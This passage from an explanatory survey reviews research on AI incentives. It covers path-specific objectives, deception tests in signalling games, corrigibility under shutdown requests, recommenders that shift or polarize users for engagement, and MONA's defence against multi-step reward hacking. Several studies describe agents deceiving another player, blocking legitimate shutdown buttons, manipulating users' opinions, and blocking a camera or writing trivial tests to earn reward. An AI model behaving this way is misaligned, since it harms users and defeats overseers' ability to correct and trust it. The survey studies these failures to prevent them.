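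2. Give Z the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action ā.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected total reward in this altered model.

In symbols, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values Z_ā that it would have had under the default action. Fixing the later policy turns the problem into a single decision, so the path criterion applies. The arrows out of Z remain, which means that the agent still responds to the delicate state as it finds it.

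Designers can choose the values of Z in three ways. In a recommender system with users' opinions as the delicate state, they would be:

- *Policy baseline:* simulate how opinions would develop under a trusted policy, for example one that shows posts at random. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- *State baseline:* use a rule for how opinions tend to change by themselves.
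- *Fixed state:* assume that opinions stay as they are now, which is reasonable if they change little.

Whichever method designers choose, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. Current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed state, the present reward function, and the redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* does the same with a model of the user's preferences. Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. Proposals that base the reward function on what would have happened without the agent's influence also use a policy baseline. Context swapping is related but weaker, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has influenced. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the general idea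 of ignoring effects through a chosen channel, mostly for single decisions. Farquhar and colleagues say that these methods are safe only if the state they protect is stable, and that the earlier work had not acknowledged this.

### Why experiments are not enough

The objective requires knowing what Z would have been if the agent had taken a different action. For effects over one step, one can find this out by taking the default action many times and recording what happens to Z, but experiments generally can't provide it for effects over several steps.

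Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, showed that some path-specific effects cannot be determined by any set of experiments. This happens when the action reaches some variable W by a path that the objective keeps, and one kept path and one cut path then lead from W to the outcome. They call W a *recanting witness*, because along one path it must take the value it would have if the agent had taken the action, and along the other the value it would have if the agent had not. In the general graph, the ordinary state S one step after the action is a recanting witness, because it affects later reward both directly, which the objective counts, and through Z, which the objective leaves out.

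Their proof uses two models that no experiment can tell apart. In both, W is 0 or 1 and depends on the action and on a hidden factor with three equally likely values:

| Hidden factor | Model 1: W under default | Model 1: W under action | Model 2: W under default | Model 2: W under action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, an experimenter will find that W = 1 with probability 2/3 under the default and 1/3 under the action. But the action changes W every time in Model 1 and only one time in three in Model 2.

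Now suppose the outcome is 1 if W is 1 along either path, and is otherwise decided by a coin toss. The cut path carries the value W has under the default, and the kept path carries the value W has under the action. In Model 1, one of these values is always 1, so the outcome is always 1. In Model 2, both values are 0 a third of the time, and the coin gives 0 in half of those cases, so the outcome is 1 with probability 5/6. An experimenter who does not know which model is correct therefore cannot calculate the path-specific effect.

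In a simulation, designers can avoid this problem by replaying the same random numbers under both actions. Outside simulations, they have to rely on assumptions or approximations. If an approximation does not depend on the agent's action, it does not restore the incentive to control Z even when it is poor, but it may lead the agent to misjudge which action is best.

### Barging someone into a river

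Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path always works but is slow, so its reward is 1. The short path has a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying to take it achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which gives a reward of 0 and clears the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

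With a fixed-state baseline, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path no matter what the agent does. The last column of the table shows an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging. It represents what the designers care about but, by assumption, could not write into the reward function.

| Plan | Actual reward | Reward with the person held on the path | Oracle return |
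|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then short path | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Barge, then long path | 1 | 1 | −10 |

An ordinary agent barges and takes the short path, earning a reward of 10 and an oracle return of −1. The path-specific agent takes the long path, and its reward and oracle return are both 1. Designers could get the same behaviour here by adding any penalty above 9 for barging. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where they cannot specify such a penalty.

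With the person held on the path, barging and then taking the long path earns as much as taking the long path immediately. Any discount factor below 1 would break this tie in favour of the long path, but the printed payoffs do not include one. The tie matters because an agent that barged out of indifference would find the person in the river at its next decision and then take the short path.

In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the fixed state for the next decision is "in the river", so the agent takes the short path. It did not put the person there in order to clear the way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this response to a changed situation desirable in many cases.

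They report an average reward of 1.43 and an oracle return of 0.9 for this agent. These figures fit a 5% chance of a mistake at each step, as if random actions came only from the two that have an effect in the current state. The average reward is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1) = 1.43, and subtracting 0.05 × 11 for accidental barging gives an oracle return of 0.88. If random actions came equally from all three actions, the figures would be about 1.30 and 0.92. Under the first assumption, an agent that kept choosing the long path after an accident would have an oracle return of only about 0.47.

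Farquhar and colleagues do not describe a training run for this example. Apart from the tie and the exact rule for random actions, the results follow from the payoffs and the definition of the objective. The example shows that the definition works as intended in a simple case but doesn't test whether a learning algorithm would find this policy. They did train agents in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it.

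### Deception as a causal path

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives on agents that could gain by deceiving another player. They use a definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

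- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The signaller does not believe the claim.

The definition refers only to behaviour. The target believes a claim if it acts as if it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. The signaller intentionally causes a decision if getting that decision is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the decision were guaranteed anyway, the signaller would be content with the other policy.

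*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause a variable only if the graph meets the path criterion for an instrumental control incentive. If the graph does not meet this criterion, the first condition for deception fails. But meeting the criterion does not imply deception, because an honest teacher who is paid for pupils' results also influences their decisions for gain.

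### The war game

In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

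Attacking only after a retreat is the target's best policy even if the signaller always defends, because a signaller that defends is still strong 90% of the time. The signaller's rewards are then:

| Signaller's type | Honest policy | Always defend |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Weak | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.9 |

An ordinary agent therefore learns to always defend. When it is weak, defending meets all three conditions for deception: the target acts as if the signaller were strong, the signaller knows it is weak, and it defends only to prevent an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2.

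The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the signaller's choice to the target's decision. During training, the chance of an attack no longer depends on what the signaller does, so the signaller can affect only the reward for the action that suits its type, and it learns the honest policy. In the real game, the target still sees a weak signaller retreat and attacks it, so honesty lowers the average reward from 2.9 to 2.8.

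### A game that can be won only by influence

In the second game, the target bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller knows the number, sends the target a report, and earns reward when the target bets correctly. But one time in ten, the signaller would earn more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). It can always report the truth, or it can mislead the target in those cases. The target does best to follow the reports either way, because they are right at least 90% of the time.

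Here the signaller's reward depends entirely on what the target does, so cutting the arrow to the target's decision leaves the signaller no reason to prefer one report over another. The path-specific agent learns nothing, and is neither deceptive nor useful. The cut removes the incentive to inform someone along with the incentive to mislead them, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that it also rules out teaching, persuasion and coordination.

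Their alternative is a *shield*, which checks policies during training. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever the agent finds a better policy, the shield tests it for deception in every possible situation and rejects it if it fails.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Optimal, deceptive | Optimal, deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, learns nothing |
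| Shield | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The shield needs more information than the path-specific objective does. The designer must supply an honest starting policy and a way to determine what both players believe. Testing every situation is easy in the war game, which has two, and in the betting game, which has six, but Sahbane and colleagues expect it to become impractical in larger problems.

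These experiments are also weak evidence about learning. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy never changes, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policies are easy to find without training. The shielded agent is honest by construction, since the shield rejects any policy that fails the test. The path-specific agent's failure in the betting game is more informative, because it shows that a designer cannot tell from the graph alone whether cutting a path will leave the agent with anything to do.

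### Rewarding an agent as though it had refused shutdown

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tests a similar idea in a more demanding way. Hudson does not present the method as a path-specific objective, but it also sets one variable, whether a shutdown request takes effect, to a value that the agent's action cannot change. At each step, the agent chooses a move and whether to accept any shutdown request. Its reward for that step is the total discounted reward it could expect after the same move if it refused the request, plus a fixed bonus if it accepts. The agent is myopic and maximizes only the current step's reward.

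Suppose the agent can head straight for a goal, with a discounted value of 19, or first make a detour to a button that blocks shutdown requests, which lowers the value to 16 because it takes longer. With a bonus of 8 for accepting, the options are worth:

| Move | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 19 | 27 |
| Detour to the button | 16 | 24 |

The agent should go straight to the goal and accept shutdown. Blocking requests gains it nothing, because its reward is already calculated as if requests had no effect. An ordinary agent that cannot refuse would do better to take the detour if a request comes 90% of the time, because the detour is then worth 16 and going straight to the goal is worth only about 2.

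This method largely avoids the problem of effects that experiments cannot identify, because the agent can actually refuse shutdown and so learn from experience what happens when it does.

Hudson tested it with neural networks in a gridworld based on Off-Switch. One tile on the way to the goal sends legitimate shutdown requests, and another shuts the agent down through an unauthorized channel. Each has a 90% chance of taking effect and its own button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorized tile and leave the legitimate one alone. Each type of agent had 64 training runs, and the table shows the results with the legitimate tile active.

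| Agent | Accepted shutdown, unauthorized tile active | Accepted shutdown, unauthorized tile already disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% |
| Small extra reward for shutdown | 6% | 8% |
| Large extra reward for shutdown | 9% | 9% |
| Ordinary reward, unable to refuse | 0% | 2% |

Requests came 90% of the time, and agents trained with Hudson's method accepted nearly all of them. When the legitimate tile was off, these agents reached the goal in every run, so accepting shutdown did not make them worse at the task. The agents that could not refuse usually pressed the button to block legitimate requests, doing so in 63% of runs in one setting and 80% in the other. A2C had behaved much the same way in Off-Switch.

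Not all of these comparisons show what the objectives favour. The large extra reward was 128, four times the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that maximized its reward should have accepted shutdown whenever it could. The agent trained with this reward did so in only 9% of runs. All the agents had first practised on 512 episodes in which they refused every request. The next 1,024 episodes were evidently too few for this agent to learn that accepting earned much more reward, so its low acceptance rate reflects the training rather than the objective. The ordinary agents are a better comparison, because refusing shutdown was the best policy for them and they learned it.

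## Changes in users' interests in a simulated news recommender

A news recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated recommender to test whether population-based training, which had made supposedly myopic learners fail the unit tests, would also make recommenders change their users more. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulator in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* to test whether a different objective would reduce the change.

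### Users who come to like what they see

The simulator has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a level of loyalty to the service. One step runs as follows:

1. A user arrives. The chance that they belong to a given type is proportional to e raised to the power of that type's loyalty.
2. The recommender sees the user's type, predicts which type of article they will click, and puts an article in the top position.
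3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The user type's loyalty rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. The user type's interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, whether or not the user clicked. The simulator then rescales the ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.

Under the last rule, users always grow more interested in what they see. Krueger and colleagues base this rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before. Suppose a user type starts with equal interest in all ten article types, which is 0.32 each after scaling. If the recommender always shows it the same article type, interest in that type reaches 0.9 after about 380 recommendations, and interest in each of the others falls to about 0.15.

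Loyalty also reinforces itself. At an interest of 0.9, a hundred visits raise loyalty by 2.7, which multiplies that user type's chance of arriving, relative to the other types, by about 15.

A recommendation can therefore affect later accuracy along two paths:

- recommendation → interests → later clicks → later accuracy
- recommendation → loyalty → later visitors → later accuracy

Farquhar and colleagues count only the first path as manipulation, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. Krueger and colleagues think the second can also be a problem, because a recommender could gain by driving away users it finds hard to predict. An individual recommender does not optimize for either path, because it is a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the current click, and its loss does not include later clicks.

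### Selecting recommenders by accuracy

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the user population. They ran 20 trials in which an outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps, and 20 trials without this selection, using the same random seeds.

With selection, the recommenders learned faster and became more accurate. Users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of user types also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience.

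In this simulator, however, a more accurate recommender causes more change anyway, because it shows users their favourite type more often. Krueger and colleagues also plotted the change against accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer. At low accuracy, the recommenders under selection caused less change than the others, and they caused more only above an accuracy of about 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

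However, recommenders under selection reach a given accuracy sooner, when their users have had less time to change. This might explain why they cause less change at low accuracy. They may also spend more steps at high accuracy while their users keep changing, which could account for part of the extra change above 60%.

The published equations do not quite fit these results either. They turn the ten interests into click probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the interest. With the interests scaled as described, no article type could have a click probability above about 24%, so no recommender could predict 60% of clicks. In Farquhar and colleagues' description of the simulator, the click probability is the user's interest in the article, which can come close to 1.

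The effect of selection also depends on the user types starting out about equally common and on loyalty changing faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that fast changes in interests would alter the task too abruptly for selection to exploit them. They stress that some change is built into the simulator, and that they found selection can increase it.

Context swapping, which moves each recommender to another copy of the users after every step, had prevented most failures in the unit tests. Here, when combined with selection, it had no clear effect on how fast or how much users' interests changed. The 20 user populations start out identical but diverge during training, so what works for one may not work for another. Krueger and colleagues had not expected the method to suit this problem and ran it for completeness.

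### Scoring recommenders on users they did not change

Since the incentive comes from selection, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. The recommenders still learned from real clicks, but at selection each received the score it would have had if users' interests had followed a course it could not influence. They tried all three of their baselines for this course. The fixed state kept interests as they were at the start of training, the policy baseline used a recommender that picks articles at random, and the state baseline slightly increased each user type's interest in its favourite kind of article at every step.

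A recommender can no longer improve its score by changing users' interests, but it can still do so by building loyalty. In the real world, its recommendations can still affect users' behaviour by changing their interests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore calls this approach hiding an incentive, as distinct from removing one, for example by restricting what the system can affect. The incentive is also still present in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

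Farquhar and colleagues used 20 copies of the user population and made ten recommendations per step to save time. They trained for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. All three versions of the score slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did the drift in loyalty, which the objective was not meant to affect. The new score added less than 15% to the training time.

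Context swapping failed again, but in a different way. It slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later it acted as a regularizer, keeping recommenders from fitting one set of users too closely. This made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end of training users' interests had drifted further than they did without swapping.

The experiment fits the diagram's prediction that a recommender gains less from changing users' interests when its score leaves out the path through those changes. It also depends on direct access to users' interests, which the simulator can supply but real designers lack. Farquhar and colleagues concede that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe.

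### Why the drift continues

The new score slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a recommender that picks articles at random and learns nothing. Users' interests drifted with this recommender too, although it has no objective and so no incentive.

The rule for updating interests explains both results. An accurate recommender often shows users their favourite type, which strengthens that preference. A random recommender shows all types equally often, which gradually evens out users' interests. The average change per random recommendation is about a third as large as when a recommender always shows the same type, but it still moves users away from their initial interests. Avoiding drift would require choosing articles whose effects cancel out, and neither recommender is designed to do that.

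Krueger and colleagues had pointed out that hiding an incentive to change people does not give a system an incentive to keep them as they are. They consider this an advantage, because a system that tried to preserve its users' preferences might try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. In the simulator, users' interests are not stable, because showing an article always changes them.

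Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions and most can think critically about them. They also expect more stability in systems that one can isolate, such as the device that computes a reward. But they describe a possible case where beliefs would not be stable, in which the articles that someone finds most interesting are also the ones that radicalize them. A recommender whose only objective was to interest this person would systematically radicalize them as a side effect. Taking radicalization out of the objective would not help, because the recommender was not using it as a means to interest them.

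Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as a matter of degree that has to be determined empirically. They could not say how much harm the drift in simulated users' interests did, because they had no agreed account of which interests users ought to have.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. They define *user tampering* as influencing a user's opinions through recommendations in order to get more engagement later. Their diagram includes the user's opinions as a hidden variable, which the recommender knows only through clicks. The intended path runs

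recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

and the path for user tampering runs

recommendation → opinions → later clicks → later reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing a user's interests differs from tampering with a reward function. The reward function still counts clicks, but the user responds differently. Several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the variable the agent might tamper with carries no information about later states, but a user's opinions determine what they click next. Kasirzadeh and Evans also object that the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives*, which earns reward for predicted clicks, would poorly serve any user who became interested in politics for their own reasons.

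Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 for each click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Users change quite differently from those in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Left-wing articles have the corresponding effect on right-wing users, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite survey and field research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized.

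Showing a strong-left user only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the maximum, a recommender that starts with those eight and then switches to left-wing articles gets an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. Polarizing this user yields more clicks as long as reaching the maximum takes no more than 16 right-wing articles.

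Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, using a separate estimate for each state and action because that version provably converges to the best policy. They then ran it for 10,000 episodes with each kind of user. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles and so found out what kind of user it had.
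- In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them.
- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists mainly centrist articles. The centrists are a useful control because the recommender could not polarize them and took no such detour with them. It also used the three phases with kinds of users that were absent from its training.

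Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as *exploiting* user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. The most direct test would have been to train a second recommender in such a world, but they did not do this. Still, there would be little reason to show a left-wing user right-wing articles for a quarter of the episode if this did not affect the user's opinions.

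The recommender learned to tamper even though a simple policy not designed to do so earned about as much. That policy picks sources at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the most successful one. It still causes some polarization, because about three of its ten random choices come from the opposing side, and these also make the user more likely to click later.

### When removing the incentive would be enough

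In Krueger and colleagues' simulator, a recommender changes its users by giving them what they like, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulator it has to show them something they dislike, which loses clicks in the short run. A recommender that ignored its effect on opinions would have no reason to do this, except occasionally to find out what a user likes. It would show left-wing articles to left-wing users, which does not polarize them under the simulator's rules. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train such a recommender, but this result follows from how their simulated users respond to articles.

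So two researchers could use the same path-specific objective and reach opposite conclusions about whether it protects users. Removing the incentive leaves much of the drift in place if people come to prefer whatever they see, but it should prevent most of the harm if only opposing views polarize them. The diagrams of the two simulators contain the same kind of path from recommendations through opinions to later clicks, so we cannot tell these cases apart from the diagrams alone.

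*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a third account of how users change. In its simulation, users partly choose their own preferences, moving towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with some preferences also choose less randomly, so the recommender can get more engagement by drawing users towards those preferences.

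Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with one that maximizes engagement over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one did the same, but much less strongly. They also trained versions of both with a penalty. It lowers the score when users would have liked the chosen items less under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. The table shows how much users would value the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

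| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored best when judged by its users' final preferences and worst by the other two standards. The myopic recommender could not gain from its users' later engagement, so its results are further evidence that harm can continue without an incentive to change preferences. Penalizing the shift in preferences worked better than myopia here, but it reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences.

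The penalty gives a recommender an incentive to limit its influence on users' preferences, whereas a path-specific objective only removes the incentive to influence them. The penalty therefore protects users even when their preferences are unstable, but the designers must decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that tries to stop preferences from changing, so they included the random recommender as a rough approximation of natural change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a stricter version that limits how far preferences may move from those under a baseline policy, both at any one step and in total.

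Carroll and colleagues also showed that designers may not need to observe preferences directly. They trained a model to infer preferences from past clicks, given an assumption about how users choose between items. A penalized recommender trained on users simulated by this model scored nearly as well on the sum of the three standards (15.5) as one trained with access to the true users (16.1).

### Newer simulations with other kinds of users

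Some recent simulations support the idea that exposure changes preferences. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play film viewers. When a recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The experimenters had not written this effect into an update rule, but the models may have learned it from descriptions of human behaviour in their training data, so it is weak evidence about people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests the behavioural assumptions of its simulation in a controlled experiment. In a second experiment, combining engagement-based ranking of articles with personalization increased polarization.

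Other simulations show users becoming more extreme even though the recommender does not plan. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a recommender that matches content to each user's current opinion pushes users towards the extremes, and occasionally showing them other viewpoints weakens the effect. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) varies how strongly a recommender favours content that users have liked before. In one of its two starting populations, favouring such content more strongly always made users more polarized and more radical.

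Part of such an effect can come from how much content users see rather than how it is selected. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), simulated users became more polarized with each of four recommendation methods than when they saw only their neighbours' posts. The recommenders also showed them more posts, and the differences shrank when the number of posts was the same. Researchers who compare a recommender with no recommender therefore need to control for the amount of content shown before drawing conclusions about incentives.

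The drift depends partly on the psychology the simulation assumes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that recommendations are pulling them away from their original opinion and click less often. Their opinion eventually returns to where it started, while users who keep clicking at a fixed rate drift furthest. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds a similar advantage for users who react this way, but they eventually stop clicking altogether and lose whatever they enjoyed about the service.

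Kenton and colleagues argue that a graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if the rules governing the non-decision variables do not depend on anything else in the model, such as the agent's policy. On these grounds they question several applications, including Farquhar and colleagues' work and an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans' analysis. The condition holds in the simulators because the experimenters fixed the rule by which users change. It may fail for real users who learn how a recommender behaves and change how they respond to it.

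## Short-sighted training with an overseer's approval: the camera gridworld and language-model tasks

The myopic agents in REALab learned from an approval score that already took the future into account, and they tampered only when a block happened to be within reach. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and five colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this combination of myopic agents and far-sighted approval into a general training method and tried it in a gridworld and on language models.

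The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as writing an easy test for itself and then passing it. It does not address *single-step* reward hacking, such as a chatbot flattering its user in one reply. Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. The DeepMind researchers expect future agents to find long strategies that no overseer can recognize as bad, so they want protection that doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

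### Two rewards for one step

At each step, the agent receives an immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training looks for the action with the highest sum:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,]$$

The formula leaves out later rewards. When the agent is a neural network, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps before the usual policy-gradient update, so a later reward cannot reinforce an earlier action. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer rates each step highly in advance.

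*MONA* makes the causal argument with a pair of influence diagrams and the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. In the diagram for ordinary training, every later reward is a utility node, so there are paths of the form

action → resulting state → later states → later reward

and the graph admits an incentive over everything along them. In the diagram for MONA, the action still affects later states and rewards, but none of them leads to a utility node. The graph admits an incentive only over the state that results directly from the action and over the two rewards for the current step. An agent might therefore know how to set up a later exploit and still gain nothing by doing so.

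The approval reward is a utility node, so the agent can still gain by impressing or misleading the overseer within a step. The argument also holds only if the diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before scoring it, the diagram again has a path from the action through later events to the reward.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, based on a toy model by Stuart Armstrong, is a four-by-four board with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Episodes last at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, so a camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then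 push in the first.

If the intended route takes 5 steps and the exploit takes 20, the intended route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. A second box adds 1 to the total reward, while the steps in a 50-step episode subtract at most 0.50. An agent that plans over the whole episode therefore does best to block the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

In this experiment, the researchers computed the overseer's approval from a second reward function that expresses what they wanted, with +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They found the best policy for this function, and the approval for an action depends on how valuable the next position is under that policy. A position k steps from success is worth about 1 − 0.01k, so a detour to block the camera lowers the approval.

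The researchers first used value iteration, which calculates the best actions from the rules of the environment. They varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, but with long horizons it blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes.

Neural networks trained with PPO behaved in the same way over ten runs of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates, taken from data that the DeepMind researchers published with their code:

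| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath did not repeat these training runs, so the figures are not an independent replication.

To check that the MONA agent had not just failed to find the exploit, the DeepMind researchers started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the exploit and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch. This is good evidence that the objective mattered, since the agent was already using the exploit when training began.

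### How good the approval has to be

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Even a little noise can hurt here, because a position one step closer to success is worth only 0.01 more. The noisiest approval had a standard deviation of 0.9. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

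Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval. Approval therefore mainly helps the agent solve the task, while the short horizon keeps it from exploiting the camera.

In a version with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent blocking the camera. Designers will rarely know how complex an exploit is or how long it takes, so the researchers recommend a conservative estimate when choosing the horizon.

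### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first language-model task, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code to solve it. Another language model scores the tests between 0 and 1 for validity and correctness. The reward for the code is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counts a tenth as much as the code reward. Nobody instructed the scoring model to check whether the tests cover the whole problem, so an agent can write correct tests that are trivial to pass.

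Suppose thorough tests lead to a 200-character solution that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests allow a 50-character solution that passes them all:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Ordinary training credits the tests with | MONA credits the tests with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

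Both methods used the same rewards, with ten training runs each. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its test was a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on code that always returns the same value. It received more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem properly and kept improving throughout training.

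Under the rewards in the table, MONA gives the agent no reason to write either trivial or thorough tests, which leaves a gap in the explanation. Daniel Filan (2025) raised this in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers. Lindner replied that the model did not tend to write trivial tests to begin with, and that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

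The same model scored both agents, so the comparison still shows that the reward for code caused the trivial tests. But the MONA agent's tests were probably good partly because of how that model rates tests. Lindner considers this realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd without being able to say what the agent gained from them.

Lindner told Filan that the length penalty was there to prevent a single-step exploit, in which the code lists the expected answer to each test. But the penalty also increased the benefit of trivial tests. In the sorting example, code that sorted the list would have passed the same ten tests, and returning the list unchanged saved only eight characters, worth 0.016. The researchers suspect that the penalty strengthened the behaviour.

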